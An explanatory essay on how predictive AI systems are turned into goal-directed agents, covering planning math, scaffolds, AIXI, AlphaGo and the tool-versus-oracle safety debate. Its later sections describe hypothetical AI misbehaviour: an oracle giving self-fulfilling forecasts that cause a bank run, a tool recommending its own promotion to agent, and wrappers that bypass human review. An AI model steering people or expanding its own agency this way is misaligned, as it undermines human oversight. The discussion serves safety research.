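# How Quickly Advances in Prediction Are Turned into Goal-Directed Agents

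## Predictors, agents and the time between them

Some AI systems only predict. After its initial training, a language model assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. A video model does the same for the next frame, and a network trained on game records does it for the next move. Other systems choose actions for their expected effect on a goal and then carry them out. Engineers have repeatedly used predictive systems to build systems that act. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, contained a network that had learned to predict human experts' moves. Auto-GPT, which appeared in 2023, was little more than ordinary code that called a language model again and again.

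The *lag* is the time between a predictor's publication and the creation of an agent built on it. It matters for AI safety because several proposals for getting the benefits of advanced AI without its dangers rely on systems that predict or advise but pursue no goals. If other people can turn such a system into an agent within weeks, these proposals also have to address what those people might do.

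### The basic terms

A *predictor* is a system trained only to get the probabilities right for the next word, frame, move or event. Its training does not reward it for the effects of its answers. For example, a phone keyboard suggests "you" after "thank" because people usually type that, regardless of how the message affects the recipient. Large predictors of text or video go through *pre-training*, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as weeks or months of exposure to billions or trillions of examples. The result, before any training on instructions or reward, is a *base model*.

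A *world model* predicts what an observer will see next from what the observer has seen so far and, usually, the next action. A driver at a junction who pictures the traffic down each road is using one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943, before machines could run such models, described intelligence as building an internal model of reality and using it to predict events before acting.

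Researchers disagree about whether a world model must take actions as input. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats this as one of the features that distinguish world models from other predictors, because it makes it possible to ask, for example, what would have happened if a car had turned left instead of right. Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include models that learn from video with no record of actions. Zhu adds that these passive models average over whatever behaviour their data contain. A model trained on dashboard-camera footage might give a 60% chance that the car turns left at a certain junction, but that doesn't help a driver decide whether to turn left.

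A *policy* is the rule or network that maps what an agent has seen to its next action. "Take an umbrella if the sky is grey" is a policy. Zhu writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h and the task g, so a policy can itself be a predictor. A network that learns to predict what a human driver would do next becomes a driving policy when someone connects its output to the steering.

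*Reward* is a number that measures how well things are going, like the score in a video game. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard formulation, in which the agent's goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards over time. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training by trial and error, in which actions that earn more reward become more likely. A dog that sits because sitting has brought it biscuits has learned this way.

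An *agent* chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal and carries them out. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* gives the example of software that plans a summer holiday. It books the flights, hotel and restaurants, takes account of a peanut allergy, and tries another airline if the best flight is full. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an AI agent does such things "with little to no human oversight". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and what it is able to do. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but unable to affect anything.

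### From a forecast to a choice

Suppose a predictor supplies P(outcome | history, action), the probability of each outcome given everything seen so far and one candidate action. Someone then writes down a score for each outcome. The expected score of an action is

expected score(action) = Σ P(outcome | history, action) × score(outcome),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. A planner picks the action with the highest expected score. All of its knowledge about the world comes from the predictor. The programmer has added a list of candidate actions, a score for each outcome and a line of code that finds the maximum.

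Take a traveller with a meeting in another city. Arriving on time scores 10, arriving late scores 4 and missing the meeting scores 0. With some invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Action | On time (10) | Late (4) | Missed (0) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book the train | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 8.0 |
| Book the flight | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 8.2 |
| Hire a car | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 6.8 |

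The planner books the flight. If missing the meeting would be a disaster, and we lower its score from 0 to −10, the train falls to 7.5, the flight to 6.7 and the car to 6.3. The planner now books the train, even though the predictions haven't changed. The same predictor can therefore serve agents with quite different goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes this point with a drone that could deliver either a pizza or a bomb.

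So far the program has only done arithmetic, and whether it counts as an agent depends on what happens to the answer. Holden Karnofsky, quoted at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating the best action. A tool then displays that action to a user, while an agent executes it. In the travel example, the agent differs from the tool in having permission to use a credit card.

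*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, which can be tested without looking inside the system. In one example, a mouse on ice has a square on either side. It reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 by heading right and 0.30 by heading left. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows this goes left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

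Most policies that come out of RL fail the test by themselves, because they no longer adapt once training stops. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the policy and its training process together as the agent. That seems the right reading for a history of how predictors became agents, since in these systems the goal came from training.

Planning is harder than the formula makes it look, partly because the probabilities have to describe what would happen if the planner took the action, and records of other people's behaviour may not show that. For example, travellers who drove may have nearly always arrived on time only because most of them lived nearby. Zhu similarly warns that ordinary pre-training does not guarantee that language models will make reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

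Small prediction errors can change the choice too. If the flight's true chance of arriving on time is 0.75 and its chance of missing the meeting is 0.20, its expected score is 7.7 and the train was the better choice. Picking the highest-scoring action tends to favour whichever action the predictor has overrated. The number of possible plans also grows quickly with their length. Three options at each of ten steps make 59,049 sequences, so real planners examine only a sample or discard unpromising branches early. Many also carry out just the first action of the best plan, look at the result and plan again, which engineers call model predictive control.

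### Five ways of wrapping

*Wrapping* means making a predictor part of an agent. The most direct way is to search over predictions, as in the travel example. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, a planner of this kind for websites. It proposes several actions, prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe how the page would change after each one, and prompts it again to rate each imagined result as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). In the paper's example, the options are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. "Electronics" gets the highest average rating, 0.8, so WebDreamer clicks it. On 100 tasks on real websites, WebDreamer succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 26% for an agent that did not look ahead. But GPT-4o had already been trained on instructions and human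 feedback, so this is not a clean example of wrapping a base model.

Search takes time at every decision. A policy can instead practise in advance inside a world model, a method known as *imagination training*. The policy picks an action, the world model generates what would follow, a judge supplies a reward, and RL adjusts the policy. After training, the policy can act without planning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment for this purpose, including the web, Android phones and a command terminal. Simulated practice can also work without RL. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to imitate 1,000 simulated episodes did as well as one trained on the same amount of real data. However, a policy trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's mistakes.

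A predictor can also be used to choose actions without search or RL, by conditioning on a desired outcome. A model learns to predict actions from records that include how well things turned out. The user then specifies a good result, and the model predicts the actions that go with it. Decision Transformer, one of Zhu's examples, does this with a desired total reward. Unlike maximising, this method can favour a less effective action because it was common in the records. Suppose 60% of past travellers took the train, 20% flew and 20% drove, with the on-time rates in the table. Among those who arrived on time, about 62% had taken the train and 24% had flown, so a model conditioned on "on time" would usually pick the train, although the flight is more punctual. A video predictor can be used in a similar way if it is paired with an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that infers which action leads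 from one observation to the next. The predictor generates footage of the finished task, and the inverse dynamics model turns the footage into commands.

Running a model in a loop with tools takes the least machine learning. A *scaffold*, which is ordinary program code, gives the model a goal and a record of events so far. It then reads the model's output, runs any command in it, such as a web search, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn even their own proposed non-agentic system into an agent this way, by asking it what to do to reach a goal and continuously feeding back the result of each action.

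Further training on reward changes the model's weights. In RL from human feedback, developers reward outputs that people prefer; in RL with verifiable rewards, they reward answers that a program can check, as in mathematics or coding. When the reward depends on what the model's own actions bring about, the model no longer fits the definition of a predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its design allows agency in a scaffold that people can audit, but training the predictor on feedback from its own interactions would bring back the pressure to steer events, which the design is meant to exclude. Developers often combine the methods, for instance by putting a reward-trained model into a scaffold.

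### Measuring the lag

Measuring the lag between a predictor and an agent built on it requires a start date and an end date, and choosing each involves some judgement. The natural start is the predictor's publication, because outsiders can then learn that it exists and how it works. There are three reasonable end points. A *first demonstration* is when an agent runs at all, a *useful result* is when an agent beats the alternatives on a real task or an accepted test, and *general deployment* is when the agent is in wide use.

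Suppose a laboratory publishes a video predictor in March 2020 and lets other people use it from September. In December 2020 a university group uses it to steer a toy robot. In June 2022 a robot built on the predictor beats every rival method on a standard test, and in March 2024 such robots are in ordinary warehouses. The three lags are 9, 27 and 48 months if measured from publication, and 3, 21 and 42 months if measured from the date of access. The same history can therefore yield a lag of three months or of four years, so a reported lag means very little unless its start and end points are given.

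The middle end point, a useful result, is the hardest to apply because it depends on which alternatives count. On all three of Gu and colleagues' tests, WebDreamer beat the agent that did not look ahead. But on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on practice websites, it succeeded 23.6% of the time, while an agent that explored by actually clicking through the pages reached 26.2%. That agent was four to five times less efficient, and it relied on resetting the site to undo its clicks, which is not possible on the live web. WebDreamer can therefore fairly be called a useful result for live websites, but this is doubtful for the practice ones.

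The start of the lag is also hard to date when a predictor has several versions. If an agent runs on the third version, the lag is longer when counted from the first version's release than from the third's. Counting from the first is better for measuring how long a kind of predictor existed before anyone made it into an agent, while counting from the third is better for measuring how quickly people exploit a new release.

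Secrecy can also distort the dates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model's release from the deployment of a finished system, and notes that outsiders know little about systems that companies use only internally. A laboratory may have had an agent running before it published the predictor, in which case the public record overstates the lag.

A more basic problem is selection. The full lag is measurable only for predictors that have become agents. If a predictor has gone five years without being turned into an agent, we know only that its lag is longer than five years, and it may never end. Leaving such cases out makes the typical lag look shorter than it is.

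### Predictors that train together with their agents

Some systems have no lag to measure. The chance of an action and its result together is the chance of the action times the chance of the result given that action:

P(action, result | history, task) = P(action | history, task) × P(result | history, action, task).

The first factor on the right is a policy and the second is a world model, so a network that learns the left-hand side learns both at once. Robotics researchers have built a family of such systems, called *world action models*, which *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) defines as policies that couple their choice of actions to a prediction of what they will observe. Zhu cites Fast-WAM, which learns to predict future video frames along with actions. After training, it can act without generating frames, and it performs about as well as systems that generate both. An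 earlier system, DeepMind's 2019 game-playing program MuZero, also learned its model of the game alongside the search that used it.

In systems like these, the predictor and the agent are published together, so the lag between them is zero whether people are quick or slow to wrap predictors. Including these zeros in an average would only make wrapping look faster, so they should be counted separately. The exception is a joint system that starts from an already published predictor, such as a video generator that a robotics team then trains further on actions. In that case, the lag runs from the predictor's original publication.

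## Early cases, 1964 to 2016

Three predictors from before the era of large language models became agents. One took 36 years and resulted in a formula that no computer can evaluate. Another took 14 years and resulted in a program that played small games. The third took 10 months and resulted in a program that beat a professional Go player.

### Universal prediction and AIXI

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a general method for predicting how a sequence of symbols continues. History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory* dates the paper's two parts to March and June of that year, and an earlier account of the results to 1960. The method considers every program for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) bases the probability of a sequence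 on the lengths of the programs that produce it. In the modern form, a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The predictor keeps the programs whose output matches the symbols seen so far, then adds up the weights of those that output each possible next symbol.

Suppose only two programs match the sequence so far. One is 10 bits long and outputs a 0 next, and the other is 12 bits long and outputs a 1. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probability of a 0 is 80%. Solomonoff showed that these predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the sequence. But no computer can do the calculation exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce a given output.

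This predictor only watches. In April 2000 Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, separated passive problems, in which a system's outputs don't influence its environment, from active ones such as playing a game. Decision theory already covered the active problems if the probabilities were known, and Hutter remarked that this part was nothing new. The new step was to use Solomonoff's mixture of programs in place of the unknown probabilities. The resulting agent is now known as AIXI. Following Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, we can write its action at time t as

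aₜ = argmax{aₜ} Σ{oₜrₜ} … max{aₜ₊ₘ} Σ{oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) × Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} 2^−ℓ(q)

where the braces show what each maximum or sum ranges over. The terms are easiest to read from right to left:

- 2^−ℓ(q) is the weight of program q, which is ℓ(q) bits long.
- U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) is the output of a universal Turing machine U that runs q with the agent's actions as input. Each q is a candidate explanation of how the world responds to actions.
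- The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce every observation o and reward r so far and then go on to produce one particular imagined future. This is Solomonoff's predictor with actions added.
- rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ is the total reward in that future, which extends m steps beyond the present one.
- The maxima and sums alternate because the agent chooses its actions but not what comes back. The formula takes the best action at each step and a weighted total over the possible responses.
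- argmax picks out the first action of the best plan.

This is the travel planner's calculation from the previous section, repeated over m + 1 steps. The weights don't add up to 1 as probabilities would, but rescaling them would not change which action comes out best.

For a one-step example, suppose the two programs above, with weights in the ratio 4 to 1, now describe a machine with two levers. In the shorter program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the longer one, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives a reward of 3. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the left lever and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left one. If it gets no reward, the shorter program is wrong, and AIXI pulls the right lever next. Hutter's retrospective, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), describes all of AIXI's learning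 this way, as the elimination of programs that no longer fit the history.

Hutter also defined a version that a computer could run in principle. It tries every program up to l bits long for t steps each, which takes time proportional to t × 2^l. For programs of 1,000 bits, 2^l is roughly 10^301. AIXI was therefore an agent only on paper, and the 36 years don't include the time to a first demonstration. A missing ingredient probably doesn't explain the delay, since Richard Bellman and others had worked out the mathematics of sequential decisions in the 1950s.

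### Context tree weighting and its agent

*The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) describes a way to compress data. A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely symbols, so better predictions make smaller files. Ideally, a symbol with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is one bit if p is 1/2 and three bits if p is 1/8.

Their method predicts a string of 0s and 1s one bit at a time from the bits just before, which form the context. For each context, it counts which bits came next. If these were *a* zeros and *b* ones, it sets the probability that the next bit is 1 at (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so three ones and one zero give 3.5/5 = 0.7. The hard part is deciding how far back to look. A short context may leave out useful information, while a long one may have occurred too rarely for its counts to be reliable. A predictor can also use longer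 contexts in some cases than in others, and even with a limit of five bits there are 458,330 ways to choose the set of contexts.

Context tree weighting averages over all of these arrangements without listing them. For each context n, it computes

P(n) = ½ × K(n) + ½ × P(n0) × P(n1),

a rule that Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) restate in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*. K(n) is the probability that simple counting gives to the bits seen after context n, and n0 and n1 are the two contexts that reach one bit further back. Half the weight thus goes to the possibility that earlier bits don't matter, and half to the possibility that they do. At the maximum length there is nothing further to split, so P(n) is just K(n). Complicated arrangements end up with less weight, much as long programs do in Solomonoff's method, but here the work for each new bit grows only in proportion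 to the maximum context length.

In September 2009, Veness and colleagues, including Hutter and David Silver, used this predictor to build a working approximation of AIXI. The predictor needed only a small change. The program adds the bits of each chosen action to the history without updating any counts for them, so it learns to predict observations and rewards given the actions, but not the actions themselves.

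For planning, the team used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all. Each simulation starts from the present and follows actions that did well in earlier simulations or have rarely been tried. The predictor supplies an observation and a reward after each action. When the simulation reaches an unexplored part of the tree, it continues with random actions. The program then updates the average reward of every action along the path, and when time runs out it takes the action with the highest average. It usually ran 500 simulations per move while learning.

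One of its test problems, Tiger, shows why planning ahead matters. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Opening the door with the gold earns 10 points, and opening the door with the tiger loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the door that seems safe is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. If a second report agrees with the first, the chance that the door is safe rises to about 97%, and opening it is worth about 6.7 points. A good agent therefore listens again, even though listening itself earns nothing.

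The other problems included three small mazes, noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random, a three-card version of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit. The agent had to learn how each one worked from experience. On eight small problems, it matched or beat two rival learning programs and came close to optimal play. The experience it needed ranged from 2,500 moves for a maze containing a piece of cheese to 5 million for the poker game. Searching for each move took 0.1 to 12.6 seconds on an eight-core workstation.

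Veness and colleagues also tried a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could see only nearby walls and whatever lay in a straight line from it. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. The team thought it unrealistic to expect their predictor to cope with real images or sound.

This agent appeared a little over 14 years after the predictor was published. The gap is nearly 17 years if counted from the January 1993 conference for which the inventors first wrote up the method, according to their *Context-Tree Weighting Project* page. Similar predictors were used in agents sooner. Veness and colleagues mention BLHT, a 1997 algorithm that also combined a tree of contexts with planning, although it used only the most probable tree.

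### Dyna

The basic design for combining a learned predictor with an agent predates context tree weighting. Sutton (1990) presented Dyna in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. In Dyna, a single learning process alternates between the real world and a learned model of it. After each real step, the agent updates its estimate of how good the action was and records the result in its model. It then picks a situation and an action, looks up the result in the model, and updates its estimate as if the step had really happened.

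In the variant called Dyna-Q, the update for an action a in situation s, which earned reward r and led to situation s′, is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Q is the estimated value of an action, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, suppose an agent walks a corridor with a reward of 1 at the far end, with α set to 1 and γ to 0.9. After its first successful walk, only the final step has a value, which is 1. Without a model, the agent has to walk the corridor again to give the second-to-last step a value of 0.9, but with one it can rehearse the steps it remembers and pass the values 0.9, 0.81 and so on back to the start without moving.

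Dyna is imagination training in its simplest form. In his later overview, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991), Sutton stresses that the agent acts without stopping to plan, and that the learned models it trains on are often wrong. Dyna has no lag to measure, because Sutton designed the model and the agent together. But it shows that by 1990 reinforcement learning researchers knew how to use a predictor to train an agent.

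### Go: from move prediction to AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can search every possibility. From the early 2000s, several groups trained programs to predict where experts would play. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) lists results in which accuracy rose from 25% in 2003 to 41% in 2013, on varying test sets. These predictors played poorly on their own, and some lost consistently to the free program GNU Go, but some were already part of agents. Crazy Stone used a predictor with 35% accuracy to guide its tree search, a method its developer published in 2007.

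Two papers in December 2014 improved the prediction of expert Go moves. Clark and Storkey trained deep neural networks that predicted 41.1% and 44.4% of expert moves on two collections of games and consistently beat the program GNU Go. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported 55% accuracy for a 12-layer network trained on games from the KGS Go server. Huang, a strong amateur player, predicted 52% of the moves on a sample of the same positions.

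Maddison and colleagues turned the network into a player by having it play the move it predicted as most likely. It beat GNU Go in 97% of games, while a small 3-layer network with 37.5% accuracy won 3.4%. The network also took each player's rank as an input, so they could have it predict the move of a stronger or weaker player. Against a fixed opponent, it won 49% of games when set to imitate the lowest expert rank and 68% when set to imitate the highest, an early case of turning a predictor into a better agent by conditioning. In the same paper, they combined the network with a tree search, and this version beat the network alone in 87% of games.

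AlphaGo took this combination much further. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a *policy network* to predict human moves from about 28 million positions. They then improved a copy of it with reinforcement learning, playing it against earlier versions of itself with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a day, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. They used the copy to generate 30 million games of self-play and trained a *value network* to predict the winner from one position in each game. They needed this many games because a value network trained on the human games had mostly memorised their results.

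During a game, AlphaGo runs many simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest

Q + c × P / (1 + N).

Q is the move's average result so far, N is the number of times the search has tried it, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and c sets how much the search explores. (The program uses a slightly more elaborate formula.) Suppose c is 1 and one move has Q = 0.50, P = 0.40 and N = 7, while another has Q = 0.48, P = 0.20 and N = 1. They score 0.55 and 0.58, so the search tries the second move next, even though the first has done better so far and a human would be more likely to play it.

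When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate of the result with the outcome of a game played to the end by a much faster and cruder move predictor. If the value network gives 0.6 and the quick game ends in a loss, which counts as −1, the position scores (0.6 − 1)/2 = −0.2. The program includes this score in the average for each move that led there. When the search ends, it plays the move it has tried most often. The policy network limits how many moves the search considers, and the value network limits how far ahead it has to look.

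Silver and colleagues measured what each part contributed by removing it and playing a tournament at five seconds per move. They used Elo ratings, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

| Version of AlphaGo on one machine | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| All parts | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without the quick games | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network (a simpler predictor in its place) | 2,077 |
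| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |

The predictor alone was weaker than Crazy Stone, the best of the earlier programs, which was rated 1,929. The rest of the system added almost 1,400 points to the predictor's rating.

Better prediction contributed much less. The team's most accurate policy network predicted 57.0% of moves, but the version AlphaGo used in matches predicted 55.4%, hardly more than the network of December 2014. The more accurate network took over ten times as long per position, and when the team used it in the search, it won only 5% of games against the match version. The copy improved by reinforcement learning also did worse in the search than the original predictor of human moves. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans consider a wider range of promising moves, which gives the search more moves to explore.

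From 5 to 9 October 2015, AlphaGo played the European champion Fan Hui and won all five formal games. It also won three of the five informal games, which allowed less thinking time. This was the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full board without a handicap, and it came ten months after the two papers on move prediction. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, whom the *AlphaGo tutorial slides* call the top player of the past decade, by four games to one.

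### Why the gap shrank

Part of the fall in the lag from decades to months comes from the choice of dates. The lag for Go is 12 years if it runs from the 2003 neural network that predicted 25% of moves to the win over Fan Hui, not much less than the 14 years for context tree weighting. The lag for the December 2014 networks is zero if it ends at the first demonstration, since they were playing games in the papers that introduced them. Three cases picked because they ended in agents can't establish a trend, though there are real differences between them.

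Computing power is the most obvious explanation for the shorter wait between predictor and agent. AlphaGo's policy network trained for about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs) and its value network for another week, and the version that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs. However, much of this power shortened the earlier wait for a good predictor. In 2008, a Go network with a single hidden layer had predicted expert moves with only about 34% accuracy.

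Computing power also doesn't explain the 14-year gap for context tree weighting very well. In the simplest maze, the agent needed about 5,000 moves of experience and 0.1 seconds of search per move. A computer a hundred times slower could probably have done this in a day or two. The team adapted a search algorithm from 2006, but they also tried a cruder kind of planner, known by 1999, that only compares the average results of each possible first action. It did almost as well on seven of the eight small problems. It failed on a harder version of Tiger, in which the agent has to listen sitting down and then stand up before it can open a door. So researchers could probably have built a modest version of this agent about ten years earlier.

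Data made a bigger difference. Maddison and colleagues had 29.4 million positions from 160,000 human games, whereas the context tree agent had to gather all its experience itself, starting with mostly random actions. AlphaGo could also generate as many new games as its makers wanted, because the rules of Go determine exactly how each move changes the board. Its programmers wrote those rules in, so, unlike its successor MuZero, it didn't have to learn a world model.

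The most important difference between these cases may be who did the work. Solomonoff and Hutter worked decades apart. Willems and colleagues were information theorists who wanted to compress data, and a different group with another aim built an agent from their method. In Go, Maddison and colleagues built the predictor with the stated overarching goal of making a strong Go program, and all four also co-wrote the AlphaGo paper. The ten months therefore measure how long a well-funded team took to finish its own project, and may overstate that time because the team had a predictor and a search working together before it published anything. They are little guide to how quickly outsiders could have done the same with a predictor that someone else had released.

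## Proposals to keep AI a tool, 2011 to 2019

While researchers were teaching programs to play Go, a separate debate began about whether people could use a very capable AI for advice without ever letting it act. In May 2012 GiveWell, a charity evaluator, declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, a small charity working to make future AI safe. Karnofsky (2012) explained why in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. One of the three main objections was that the institute wanted to build a safe agent and had neglected the option of building a tool instead.

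### Report or execute

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky wanted a tool to also display the likely intermediate effects of the best action and some good alternatives. He thought that in nearly all existing software, programmers could separate calculating an action from executing it. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could equally have listed its best candidates with a score for each. He therefore expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, to be a tool by default.

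The idea came from emails a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky wrote the tool as a few lines of code. Like the travel planner, it loops through every possible action, scores the predicted outcomes and keeps the best one. The last line, `report($leading_action)`, displays the result.

Tallinn pointed out that anyone could connect a "trivial 'master' program" to such a predictor, which would repeatedly query it for the best next step towards a goal and carry out the answer. In his example, the master program queries the predictor for which data to send over the internet to minimise atmospheric oxygen. He asked Karnofsky whether he agreed that adding this loop would be easy. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely," because a program that can only send data might achieve less than a well-funded human.

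Karnofsky and Tallinn both thought in 2011 that wrapping a tool to make it an agent would probably be easy, but they disagreed about whether people would do it. Karnofsky wrote that connecting Google Maps to a car was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person, and that people don't let software act until they are very confident it is safe. He worried more about a malicious owner who followed the tool's advice on how to build superweapons. Tallinn expected competing groups to cut the time their systems spent waiting for humans.

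*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* gives Karnofsky's answers to other objections. Some people had told him that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code and would therefore be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop. He thought that if people built agents to get ahead of their rivals, the remedy was security measures to stop them. Others said that a tool would have to act to collect data. Karnofsky answered that it could explain what data it needed and why, and that its users could drop human review steps once they had seen the process work.

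That last answer is a large concession, since dropping review steps one by one can also turn a tool into an agent. A system administrator who commented under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described routinely writing a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible.

### Why reports can be dangerous

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that removing the last step makes less difference than it seems. Karnofsky's loop tries every possible action, but real planners have to search selectively, so their recommendations depend on how they search as well as on the user's goal. The tool's report to its user is also hard to write. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a search tree with billions of positions, so someone has to decide what makes a shorter explanation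 good. If the program picks the explanation that will leave the user best informed, it is already choosing its words for their effect on a person.

In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky wrote that getting the mathematics right for a tool "isn't much easier" than for an agent, though he didn't deny that tools might be somewhat safer. When he and Karnofsky discussed whether AIXI could be a tool, Yudkowsky objected that its predictions come from a huge mixture of programs, and nobody knows how each of them represents the world. The programs predict the next observation, but there is no obvious place to look up what a plan would do to people. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't represent the world the way its users do either, yet its developers built a display that people understand. Much of their disagreement is about whether developers can build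 such a display for a predictor of everything.

Yudkowsky also disputed that software usually waits for approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without asking anyone. These examples are a serious problem for Karnofsky's forecast, which relied on how existing software works. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) took the risks of advanced AI more seriously. He had earlier guessed that experts had good reasons not to worry about these risks, and had thought the difference between tools and agents might be one such reason.

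A related proposal was the *oracle*, an AI that acts only by answering questions. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed ways to control an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Karnofsky objected that they had pictured an agent trapped in a box, whereas his tool had no goals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that an oracle with a goal such as giving accurate answers might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world to make it more predictable.

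Suppose people ask an oracle for the probability that a certain bank will fail this month, and the answer becomes public. If the answer is 10%, depositors stay calm and the bank does have a 10% chance of failing. If it is 95%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 95%. Both answers are accurate. But a common measure of error is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. When the stated probability p is correct, this error averages p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 for the 10% answer and 0.0475 for the 95% answer. An oracle that aims to minimise its error would therefore answer 95% and cause a bank run.

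A predictor trained only on old records has no such incentive, because its answers had no effect on those records. But a commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed that Karnofsky's code doesn't specify whether its prediction function estimates what will happen if people carry out a plan or what will happen if the program displays it.

### When the best plan is to build an agent

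Armstrong later argued, in *Tools want to become agents*, that a good planning tool would often recommend turning itself into an agent. Anyone who asks such a tool for a plan has at least one powerful resource, the tool itself, so the best plan for almost any goal may be to make the tool an agent with that goal. The plan need not be explicit about this. It might involve copying the tool's software into another system, or getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

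The title and some of Armstrong's wording suggest that the tool would want this, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Suppose a shop owner asks for the cheapest way to answer 500 emails a day. A clerk would cost £100 a day, and letting the tool answer them would cost £5. If both options are on the tool's list and it estimates the costs correctly, it will recommend that the owner let it answer the emails.

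One reader objected that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. But Google Maps considers only routes, so it can't propose a change to its own software. Another reader suggested telling the tool to do one limited thing and then stop. Armstrong answered that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. He acknowledged that he had shown this only for a toy case and that finding out how far it applied to real systems would be a much longer project. In his argument, people also still have to approve the plan as the last step.

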